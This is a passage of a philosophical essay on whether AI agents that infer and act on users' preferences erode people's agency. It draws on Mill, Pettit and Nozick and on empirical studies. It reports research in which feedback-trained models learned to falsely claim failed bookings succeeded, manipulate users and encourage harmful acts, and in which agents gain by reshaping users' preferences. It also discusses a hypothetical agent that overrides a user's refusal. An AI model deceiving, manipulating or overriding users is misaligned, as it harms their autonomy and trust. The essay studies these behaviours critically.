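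In the terms used here, the power to contest then has intrinsic value as a part of freedom, if freedom is valuable in itself. Pettit's own case for freedom is more practical. *Republicanism* presents non-domination as something people have reason to want whatever else they want, because it spares them three things: uncertainty about when others will interfere, the need to watch and flatter the powerful, and a lower standing than the people around them. An infallible Rob that Alice trusts completely would cause her no uncertainty and have no use for flattery. That leaves only standing, and although Nora had a lower standing than her husband, it is less obvious that a person has a lower standing than a piece of software. The objection is easier to make against the company that owns Rob, because its managers are people who could do to Alice what she could never do to them.

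The power to contest is also hard to maintain if nobody uses it. Pettit expects a republic to need vigilant citizens who test its decisions, because officials who never meet an objection stop preparing for one. Each person can object rarely, as long as someone does. If no customer had ever cancelled one of Rob's bookings, Alice would have only the company's word that the cancel button worked.

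## The view that people form their preferences by choosing and objecting

According to the fourth view, Alice forms many of her preferences only when she chooses or objects. The arguments so far mostly depend on her preferences existing before Rob tries to infer them. Alice knows that she wants a window seat, but she may settle on Porto only when Ben proposes Madeira and she notices that she is objecting. In that case Rob cannot infer all her preferences beforehand, however much of her mail it reads, because some of them do not exist yet. If Rob decides everything for her, it also removes one of the ways she forms preferences.

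### Judgement and practice

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill says that the mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best". Mill includes "desiring" because he thought people could be better or worse at wanting things. On his account, people who never choose lose some of their own wants, as well as the chance to act on them. He describes people who have conformed for so long that they "have no nature to follow".

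Mill also considered something like Rob. He grants that a person who lets others choose his plan of life might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He then imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for them. The houses would still get built, so the loss must be of something other than the work. Mill was a utilitarian and said he was appealing to utility, but "in the largest sense", which includes people's interests as beings who develop. He is hard to classify because he thinks choosing leads to better judgement, which sounds like instrumental value, but also counts a developed judgement as part of a good life.

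Half of Mill's complaint doesn't apply to Rob. Mill was attacking custom, which gives everyone the same life, and he pointed out that a man can't get shoes to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. Rob does tailor what he does to Alice. The other half still applies, because even if the result suits her perfectly, Alice has never had to find out what she prefers.

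Suppose she compares three guesthouses in Porto herself and discovers that she doesn't mind stairs but can't stand carpet in a bathroom. An accurate Rob would have spared her the carpet anyway, so she would have slept just as well. But if she had left the choice to Rob, she couldn't have told Ben what she likes in a hotel. If Rob's bookings had then slowly got worse, she would have had little to compare them with, and a cancel button would have been less useful because she might not have known when to press it.

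### What dissenters do for a group

Mill's second chapter is about opinions rather than plans of life. He argues that a silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted one lacks. He adds that even when the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it contested hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. Only the points about prejudice and forgotten meaning apply to an infallible agent, since they don't depend on anyone being wrong.

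Psychologists have since tested parts of this view. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors. They also made fewer errors when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

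Cass Sunstein, whose argument about choosing not to choose supported delegation, draws on such results in *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003). He argues that members of a group without dissenters keep what they know to themselves and follow whoever spoke first. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each from a single city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative. Group members also agreed with one another more than before, even when they answered anonymously.

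The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied how dissenters affect other people's thinking. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, participants saw strings of letters such as "tDOGe", in which most people first notice "dog". Participants who heard that most of their group had first noticed "god", which requires reading backwards, went on to read later strings backwards too. Those who heard that only one person had seen "god" searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words, even though the lone dissenter's answer was no better than theirs. In 2001 Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with a person playing devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenter did more to stimulate original ideas. Mill had expected this, and wanted people to hear objections from those who really believe them.

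These were short tasks among strangers, and Nemeth's had correct answers, unlike the choice of a holiday. The results still suggest a loss that satisfaction scores would miss. If Rob finds a hotel that suits both Alice and Ben before either of them has spoken, they never have the argument in which Ben admits that castles have bored him for years. Alice may be happy never to object, but she can't accept this loss on behalf of the people who would have learned from her objections.

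### Preferences made while choosing

The evidence about the content of preferences comes from a different line of research. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets and, separately, to put a price on each bet. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they are worth almost the same:

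0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95

0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94

Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that people think about the odds when they choose and start from the size of the prize when they name a price.

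The reversals are a problem for Rob because they mostly go in one direction, so its model of slightly unreliable choosers can't explain them as random slips around a single ranking. If Alice's choices from lists favour the modest hotel and her bids in upgrade auctions favour the grand one, Rob has two good records and no obvious way to tell which shows what she wants. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, unlike a second who calls them as he sees them and a third who calls them as they are.

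Perhaps people have stable preferences and need practice to discover them, rather than constructing them as they choose. In 1996 the economists James Cox and David Grether had people price such bets repeatedly in an auction, where they could see the results, and after several rounds the one-sided pattern had gone. On this reading Rob would have something to infer, but only about a person who has done a fair amount of choosing. He would still have little to go on with an Alice who has left her travel to him since she was nineteen.

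### Hard choices

Even someone who thinks clearly and has all the facts can face hard choices, so the reversals may not just be a defect in how people answer questions. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A person may find neither better without finding them equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and they test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose that Alice prefers neither city, and Rob then finds a slightly cheaper flight to Lisbon. She would now prefer Lisbon if the two cities had been exactly equal for her, so if she still has no preference, they were not equal.

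Any model that gives each city a single number must rank one above the other or rate them equal. If Alice has picked each city three times, Rob's software will estimate nearly equal utilities and predict that a small discount will decide her choice. Other software lists every option that no other option beats in every respect. It would list both cities, but as Wang points out, it would also do so if Alice were indifferent between them or clearly preferred one. Language models are a more complicated case because they can describe a choice as hard.

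People can often resolve hard choices by deliberating. Wang and the philosopher Ruth Chang hold that people who do this go from having no preference to having one without learning any new facts. If so, Alice forms her preference for Lisbon when she decides, and a search of her mail the week before could not have found it. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better, in which case a sufficiently capable Rob could find the answer.

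Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick between Lisbon and Barcelona at random. So Rob seems to do little harm if he tosses a coin to choose Alice's holiday. Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced a harder choice between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin seems wrong in his case, and so does leaving the decision to an assistant.

### The result machine

Rob may not need to find a preference, though. Perhaps it can predict how Alice's deliberation would have ended and bring about the result directly. Robert Nozick imagined such a machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His result machine would produce in the world whatever result a person would have produced. He introduced it just after his better-known experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He also imagined a transformation machine, which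 would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be.

Nozick used the machines to rule out explanations for refusing the experience machine. Someone might refuse it because they want to be a certain kind of person, but the transformation machine would make them that person. They might want to make a difference to the world, but the result machine would do that for them. If they would still refuse all three, they must want something else. Nozick suggested that they want to live, as an active verb, and what disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

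An infallible Rob would be a version of Nozick's result machine limited to travel. Nozick's reaction to that machine, like other reactions to infallible agents, may not rest on principle. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already in an experience machine, many chose to stay, which suggests that attachment to how things are influences the usual refusal to enter one.

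Constructed preferences raise a different difficulty, which doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. A result machine depends on there being a fact about what the person would have done. Alice might have settled on Lisbon if she had talked to her sister and on Barcelona if she had talked to Ben, just as the students' rankings depended on whether someone asked them to choose or to name a price. Even if Rob knows all these answers, it still has to pick which conversation to simulate. It would then be making part of the decision itself, even if its predictions had always been right.

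### Whether practice elsewhere would be enough

A defender of the instrumental view can accept nearly all of this. Judgement needs exercise, as Mill says, but Alice can exercise hers elsewhere. She still chooses her clothes, argues with colleagues and votes, and Rob could leave every tenth trip to her if she needed more practice. Groups could keep their dissenters by other means. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that a person who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars loses a skill but no power that matters. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value, or to act on their values.

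This reply defeats the claim that Alice must book her own hotels. It is weaker against the rest of the argument, partly because practice may not carry over. Choosing a thousand shirts doesn't give someone a view on whether to have children, so if an agent handles all the important decisions and leaves Alice the shirts, she gets no practice at the important ones. Rob would also be deciding how much practice she gets. Parents do this when they let a small child choose between two jumpers, which is good parenting, but the parents still decide what the child can choose from.

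The point about missing preferences still holds in full, because it doesn't concern Alice's growth. If she had no preference between the cities, Rob didn't satisfy one by booking Lisbon, even if it lets her choose everything else that year. Rob decided something that was still open. This may be harmless, and Alice may even be grateful, but Rob can't justify the booking by saying she wanted it.

It is less clear that this gives her choosing intrinsic value. If a preference becomes hers partly through her choosing it, then choosing is part of having that preference, not just a way of discovering it. Anyone who cares about people having preferences of their own therefore has a reason to care about the choosing too, while someone who cares only whether people are content has no such reason.

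### Why it can pay to change the person

If people form their preferences by choosing, whoever arranges the choices can affect what they come to want. Rob might do this by accident, as when it stopped showing Alice guesthouses because chain hotels were easier to book. An agent can also have an incentive to do it, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

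Standard models of a learning agent give it a fixed reward function, which scores each thing it does. Carroll and colleagues let the person who does the scoring change. At each step t there is a state of the world s_t, an action a_t and a state of mind θ_t, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The agent's action can alter the next state of mind along with the rest of the world. An agent that tries to please the person at every moment then maximises

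R(s_1, a_1; θ_1) + R(s_2, a_2; θ_2) + … + R(s_H, a_H; θ_H)

where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. (The formula leaves out the dependence on the next state.) Nothing in the sum rewards the agent for leaving θ alone. It can raise the total by doing what the person wants, or by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows them. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points each time after that. From the third round on, its total score is higher than if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which one action changes the person permanently. If the best possible long-run average score is higher with the change than without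 it, an agent that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

Bob now approves of what happened to him. A man whose assistant had patiently got him to enjoy opera would also approve, and the same mathematics could describe both cases. Approval that follows an agent's influence is therefore very weak evidence of whether the influence was good, because the agent gets it either way. If Alice tells a survey that she loves chain hotels, Rob may have served her taste or produced it. Pettit remarks that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like his cell, and this applies all the more when the guard teaches him to like it.

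One might try to fix this by choosing more carefully whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, five of which appear here.

| Whose judgement the agent counts | Reason to count it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | She is the one living through it | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Alice's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
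| Alice's at the start | Later changes in her can't raise the score directly | It holds her to wants she might have outgrown |
| Alice's as it would have developed without the agent | It allows for ordinary growth | It gives up on helping her to grow further |
| That of every Alice she might become, each of whom must find the agent no worse than nothing | None of them has grounds for complaint | Often the agent may do nothing at all |

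The other three methods are to make the agent short-sighted, to forbid it from changing how the user's preferences would have developed without it, and to let the designer choose which judgement counts as correct. A short-sighted agent still serves clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight methods either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

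Approval can't separate good influence from bad, so we have to judge influence by how it works. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) group the usual objections to influence under five headings: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy, and service to someone else's interests. Several of these objections apply to Rob's treatment of the guesthouses, which was secret and partly for Rob's own convenience. By contrast, Alice can see the praise for chain hotels in a guidebook, and can buy a different guidebook. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, or that everything on it is always wrong.

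### Simulations and models trained on approval

The simulations in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* are an early attempt to show this shaping. A simulated person chooses among four actions 10,000 times. The actions are equally rewarding on average, and the value the person places on each one drifts at random. Without an assistant, the person keeps using all four. With an honest assistant, which recommends whichever action looks best, each recommendation slightly raises the value the person places on that action. This nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift, but by the end the person chooses a single action nearly all the time. An assistant that knows only the person's original values does less damage, and a hard limit on how far the assistant can push any value largely prevents the effect.

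These results follow from the simulations' assumptions more than they test those assumptions. The drift has no direction and tends to cancel out, while the nudge keeps favouring whatever is already ahead and eventually outweighs the drift. The simulations also leave out boredom, resentment of advice and conversations with friends. They show that a small, steady influence can add up without any bad intent, but they can't show how often this happens in people.

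In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on feedback from users played by another language model. They repeatedly adjusted it towards answers that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down. In one of the four settings, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

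In a second setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while still giving the others sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language barely changed. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

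Larger models from a different family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. All of these models are small by current standards, and no real person took part, so the experiment measured a change in the software, not in its users. The simulated users were also designed to reward bad behaviour. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can produce such tactics without anyone asking for them. In a milder case from practice, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later explained that a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

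### Changes measured in people

Sycophancy is a convenient form of influence to study because researchers can increase it and observe the effect on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It then reported two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person most readers had judged to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to an AI that took their side or one that did not.

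People whose AI had taken their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 in the real ones. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. This fits the worry about approval, since people preferred the adviser that had made them less willing to make up with someone. However, Cheng and colleagues asked people just after the conversation what they would do, and didn't measure whether anyone apologised. They also compared the two chatbots only with each other, not with having no chatbot.

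In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of thirty, on matters such as investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided without AI. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it moved people away from their leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

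Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but even the extra-sycophantic chatbot didn't push people further apart than having no chat. The most likely explanation is that a flattering adviser can still mention something the user had missed. On questions with a correct answer, people became more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found.

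Both studies' findings could be right, because the situations they tested differ. People care more about being right in a quarrel with a friend than in a forecasting task, and they know more about the quarrel than the chatbot does, so they have less to learn from its answers. Political opinions may be different again. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2025 experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive issues, although models explicitly instructed to flatter or push back sometimes changed those attitudes.

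The result from Conlon and Schwardmann is not entirely reassuring about who forms Alice's preferences. When a decision has no correct answer, people could shift away from their first leaning because they had second thoughts or because the chatbot influenced them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. People felt more confident that they had decided well, but the chatbot's influence could produce that confidence too.

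People might protect themselves by noticing when an AI is flattering them, but noticing seems to depend on someone drawing their attention to it. Participants who rated chatbots for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found the sycophantic ones far more sycophantic than the others. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a problem with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They were not warned of the difference and mostly missed it. One novice attributed the more sycophantic chatbot's lack of alternative ideas to not having asked it open questions, and people who blame themselves for an agent's failings are unlikely to object to the agent.

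### Changes inferred from conversations

Experiments last minutes or hours. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. To keep the conversations private, the researchers had Claude models read and rate them. On a test set, these ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time.

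Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might severely distort someone's picture of reality, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the typical severe case about values, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the assistant's answer without working out what they thought themselves. In other severe cases, the assistant wrote users' messages to lovers or relatives, and the users appeared to send them word for word.

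All of this concerns what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next or ask them anything, so they inferred actual changes from what people typed. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted in a way that was inconsistent with their values. Some of these users had sent messages the assistant had drafted and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may not come back to tell it, and people who have stopped noticing a problem won't report one. They found no sign that anyone's value judgements had actually changed, but that kind of change is the least likely to show up in a transcript.

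Users' ratings are closer to Rob's satisfaction scores. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently taken on false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values, but those cases were often identified by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

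These figures don't show that training on approval makes assistants worse in this respect. Sharma and colleagues tested that separately with a preference model, software that developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen to draw it into taking over the user's judgement, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged taking over.

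The high approval also does not prove that the assistant misled anyone. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left the decision to them, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Some people who ask whether they were wrong may want someone else to judge. An assistant that judges for them gives them what they want, and anyone who still objects has to explain why the wish to decide for oneself should count for more than the wish to have someone else decide.

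## Whether the wish to decide is one more preference to satisfy

A defender of preference satisfaction can answer that the wish to decide counts for no more than the wish to leave the decision to someone else. If Alice likes to choose her own hotels, that is one of the things she wants, like a quiet room or a late breakfast, and an agent that infers her wants well will notice it and ask her. If she would rather leave hotels to Rob, the agent will notice that too. On this reply, Enoch and Pettit have correctly described something many people want, but have mistaken it for something an agent owes everyone, whether or not they want it.

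The reply also changes what an infallible Rob would do. The test assumed that Rob always booked what Alice would have chosen if asked. But if she would have liked Rob to ask, then booking even the right hotel without asking isn't what she most wanted. A Rob that was infallible about everything she wants, not just hotels, would have asked.

### The borrowed book

An example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch reports from an unpublished manuscript, suits this reply well. Someone wants to borrow a colleague's book while the colleague is away. The colleague would gladly lend it but resents anyone who borrows it without asking.

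An agent that knew only that the colleague would say yes might take the book. But his preferences cover more than where the book is. He would most like to be asked and to lend it, and finding it gone would be the worst outcome for him. If nobody can reach him, he would presumably rather the book stayed on the shelf. So the prediction that he would say yes is accurate but a bad guide to what to do. Enoch suggests that cases like this may call for asking instead how an ideal adviser to the colleague would want others to treat him as he actually is. The adviser would probably tell them to wait.

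People don't always want to be asked. Enoch credits Tom Dougherty with the example of waking a train passenger at the last stop by gently touching her. This seems permissible because she would plausibly have consented, and hardly anyone would be offended at not having been consulted. Enoch also describes a patient who wants a blood transfusion because she wants to survive, but who believes that her religion forbids consenting to one, though not necessarily receiving one. If the doctors ask, she has to refuse the transfusion she wants. Enoch isn't sure whether they should give it to her. A defender of preference satisfaction can at least describe how these people differ, since the colleague wants to be asked, the passenger doesn't care, and the patient would much rather not be.

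### Putting a number on being asked

In the off-switch game, asking is worth only the information it brings. To include the wish to be asked, let Δ be the gain from information, c the cost of asking, and v the value to Alice of being asked, apart from any effect on which hotel she gets. Rob should ask when

Δ + v > c

Suppose the burden of asking is 2, as in the hotel calculation, and Rob is already certain Alice will like the hotel, so Δ is zero. If v is 3, asking makes her better off by 1, so Rob asks anyway. If v is 1, asking makes her worse off by 1, so Rob stops asking. The table shows the net gain from asking for the same three ranges of uncertainty as before.

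| Rob's range for the utility of booking | No wish to be asked (v = 0) | Weak wish (v = 1) | Stronger wish (v = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| −10 to 30 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 to 20 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Even a weak wish to decide changes the middle row, where Rob would otherwise have booked without asking. The value of v will also vary between decisions. Alice might put it at 30 for her parents' anniversary trip and at −1 for her seat on the train to work, because being asked about the seat would mostly be an interruption.

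Rob may not know v, but it can ask about that too. Suppose it thinks v is equally likely to be 3 or 1. Asking about every hotel and never asking are then equally good on average. If Rob knew v, it would ask only when v was 3, and so gain 1 in half of the cases, or 0.5 per booking. Asking Alice once whether she likes being asked would lose 2, which Rob would make up after four bookings. This is a good argument for letting people tell an assistant which decisions to check with them.

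However, most people want their answer to settle the matter, not just to be asked. Neth's overconfident Rob asks Alice, listens to her refusal and books anyway, like a waiter who takes an order and then brings a different dish. If v is to describe a wish worth satisfying, it has to be the value of Alice's answer settling the matter, and Rob provides that only if it would stop when she said no.

### A say that lasts while Rob thinks she wants it

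Even then, when Rob is sure about the hotel, Alice has a say only as long as Rob puts v above 2. Suppose she answers its last few questions with just "fine", and Rob lowers its estimate from 3 to 1. Rob then stops asking just when its estimate of how much she wants a say needs correcting. Even if Rob never got v wrong, her say would depend on Rob, as Pettit says an open door depends on the doorkeeper's mood.

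The best answer is that Alice may want a veto that works even when Rob has concluded that she doesn't want one. That is a preference like any other, and Rob can satisfy it only by giving up the power to reconsider, for example by arranging with her bank that no payment goes through without her approval. After that, her veto no longer depends on Rob's inferences. She has it because Rob once inferred that she wanted it, but people often owe their rights to somebody else's decision. A king may grant a charter because he thinks his subjects would like one, and if he can't take it back, their rights no longer depend on his goodwill.

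So the objection succeeds against an agent that keeps Alice's say under review, but not against one that binds itself to respect it. Preference satisfaction is compatible with either agent, but it supports binding only for people who want it enough to accept the drawbacks, such as a fare that goes up while the bank waits for Alice to find her phone.

### People who have stopped minding

Alice's wish to be asked can fade. Suppose v, the value she places on being asked, is 3 and the burden of being interrupted is 2, so Rob asks. Then she has a busy month at work, the burden rises to 4, and Rob stops asking. By the end of the month she is used to finding trips that Rob has put in her calendar, and v has fallen to 1. The burden goes back down to 2, but this is still more than v, so Rob doesn't start asking again. Rob has followed her wishes at every step, but she has lost her say over the trips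 because of one busy month.

Treating the wish to decide as one more preference seems similar to saying that a prisoner becomes free by learning to like his cell. If an agent owes people a say only because they want one, it doesn't owe one to people who have come to accept having none. That acceptance is probably most complete where people have gone without a say the longest.

A defender can reply that Rob should use the value Alice would put on having a say if she understood how she had stopped caring. The defender could use the ideal adviser that Enoch mentions here. This reply handles the busy month fairly well, because many people who saw what had happened would want at least the option back. But suppose Rob tells the actual Alice the whole story and she says she likes things as they are, while Rob's model predicts that a wiser Alice would disagree. If Rob then goes on asking, it is pestering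 her for the sake of a hypothetical Alice. It would again be reinterpreting her refusal, this time her refusal to be consulted.

People who think the decision is Alice's to make have a simpler account, because they can distinguish waiving a say from losing it. As with any delegation, Rob can decide without asking Alice for as long as she likes, provided she can have the decisions back when she asks. The weakness of this account is that it gives her a claim to something she doesn't want and may never have wanted. A defender of preference satisfaction will ask what good that claim does her, and could get nearly the same result by having Rob check once a year that she is still happy not to be asked.

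### What a record of choices leaves out

All of this assumes that Rob can find out how much Alice cares about deciding. Its main evidence is her past bookings, and in most of those she decided for herself. Suppose her utility for a hotel c is u(c), plus v for having chosen it herself. In the standard model of a slightly unreliable chooser, the probability that she picks it is

P(c) = exp(β(u(c) + v)) / Σ exp(β(u(k) + v)) = exp(β · u(c)) / Σ exp(β · u(k))

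where the sum runs over all the hotels k she could have picked. The same v appears in every term, so it cancels. Rob would see the same pattern of bookings from an Alice who loved choosing and from one who hated it, and another ten years of such records wouldn't help, because they never vary who decides.

Her records may include a few exceptions, such as the work trips she left to Rob, but these are hard to interpret. If choosing a hotel takes some effort, and Rob would have picked one that was just as good, handing over the task shows only that she valued deciding less than avoiding that effort. She may care a good deal about deciding but have had a deadline that week.

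Ratings can have the same gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that the pairwise comparisons used to train assistants don't show why a person preferred one answer, or how strongly, and can't record a wish that nobody asked about. If both answers pick a hotel for the user, comparing them won't show that she wanted to pick it herself.

Economists have run experiments in which they vary who decides, hold the results constant, and see what people will give up to keep deciding for themselves.

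### Experiments in which deciding costs money

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz put participants in pairs. One member of each pair, the principal, had the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely but cost money. The principal could keep this right or hand it to the other participant, and named the minimum effort from that participant that would make handing it over worthwhile. At that level, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

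Keeping the decision and giving it up each amount to a lottery, with known chances of known sums for both people. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered principals the same lotteries with no decision to make, and measured the certain sum they would accept in place of each. Someone who cared only about money, risk and the other person's share would have valued both lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the lottery they had demanded for giving up the decision 16.7% more than the one they got by keeping it, so they had required a better deal to give it up. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority valued the right to decide beyond its instrumental benefit.

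This is the best controlled of these experiments, because its second part removes differences in risk, payoffs and generosity all at once. But it measured what people wanted in exchange for handing a decision to another person whose interests partly conflicted with theirs. Rob is supposed to have no interests in Alice's holidays, and people might hand over a decision more easily if they believed that.

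Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. An earlier version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes the design. In the main conditions, participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, looked at each logic question for 15 seconds. They then estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer it correctly, and the payment rules rewarded honest estimates. Next, they made ten choices between winning $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly and winning $20 if their partner answered one of theirs correctly. Both bets paid either $20 or nothing, so attitudes to risk didn't matter. Because the experimenters had each person's estimates, they could also separate a wish for control from overconfidence.

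Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. Owens and colleagues found that participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

People varied widely around that average. In the 2012 version, 69 participants behaved as if they had a fixed price for control. On a cautious reading of their choices, 45 would pay nothing for it, 18 would pay something, and 6 would pay to avoid it. The price also mattered. When participants' own question looked about as promising as their partner's, they mostly bet on themselves, but when the estimated chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, they nearly always took the better bet. An agent that tried to satisfy each person's wish for control would therefore ask some people often and others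 rarely.

People might also bet on themselves because they know more about their own abilities than a stranger's and dislike the unknown. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some groups more information about their partners. The average premium per person didn't fall, but when they pooled all the choices, the premium nearly disappeared in the best-informed group, where a few participants repeatedly paid to avoid relying on themselves. This leaves some doubt about how much of the effect is a wish for control.

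This experiment also differs from Alice's situation. A person who bets on herself in a quiz makes her earnings depend on her own performance, which may just be more fun, whereas Alice's veto would let her stop something another party has decided. Neri and Rommeswinkel tested why people value decision rights in a laboratory experiment, and found that not wanting others to interfere in their outcomes mattered more than a preference for freedom or for power. That seems true of the colleague, who presumably doesn't enjoy conversations about lending books. It is less clear that people dislike interference from software as much as interference from another person.

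Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) studied something closer to Rob, because the alternative to deciding for oneself was relying on a statistical model. In one experiment, participants could earn a bonus by accurately forecasting students' results on a standardised test, using either their own forecasts or the model's. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points, about 70% chose it, and the share was similar when the limit was five points or two.

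*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* mentions this forecasting work as something a preference for authorship could explain. People may want to have had a hand in a result even if they barely changed it. But the forecasting experiment did not remove instrumental motives, because participants were paid for accuracy and may have believed that their adjustments would improve the forecasts. That explanation is somewhat weakened by the fact that participants valued being able to adjust by two points as much as by ten, since a two-point adjustment can't correct a large mistake.

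The finding is convenient for designers, perhaps too convenient. If Alice feels better about a hotel because Rob let her choose the pillow, Rob can easily win her acceptance without giving her any power to refuse the hotel. Contributing to a decision is different from being able to stop it, and a rise in the number of people who accept an agent's decisions doesn't show whether they could stop those decisions or only contribute to them.

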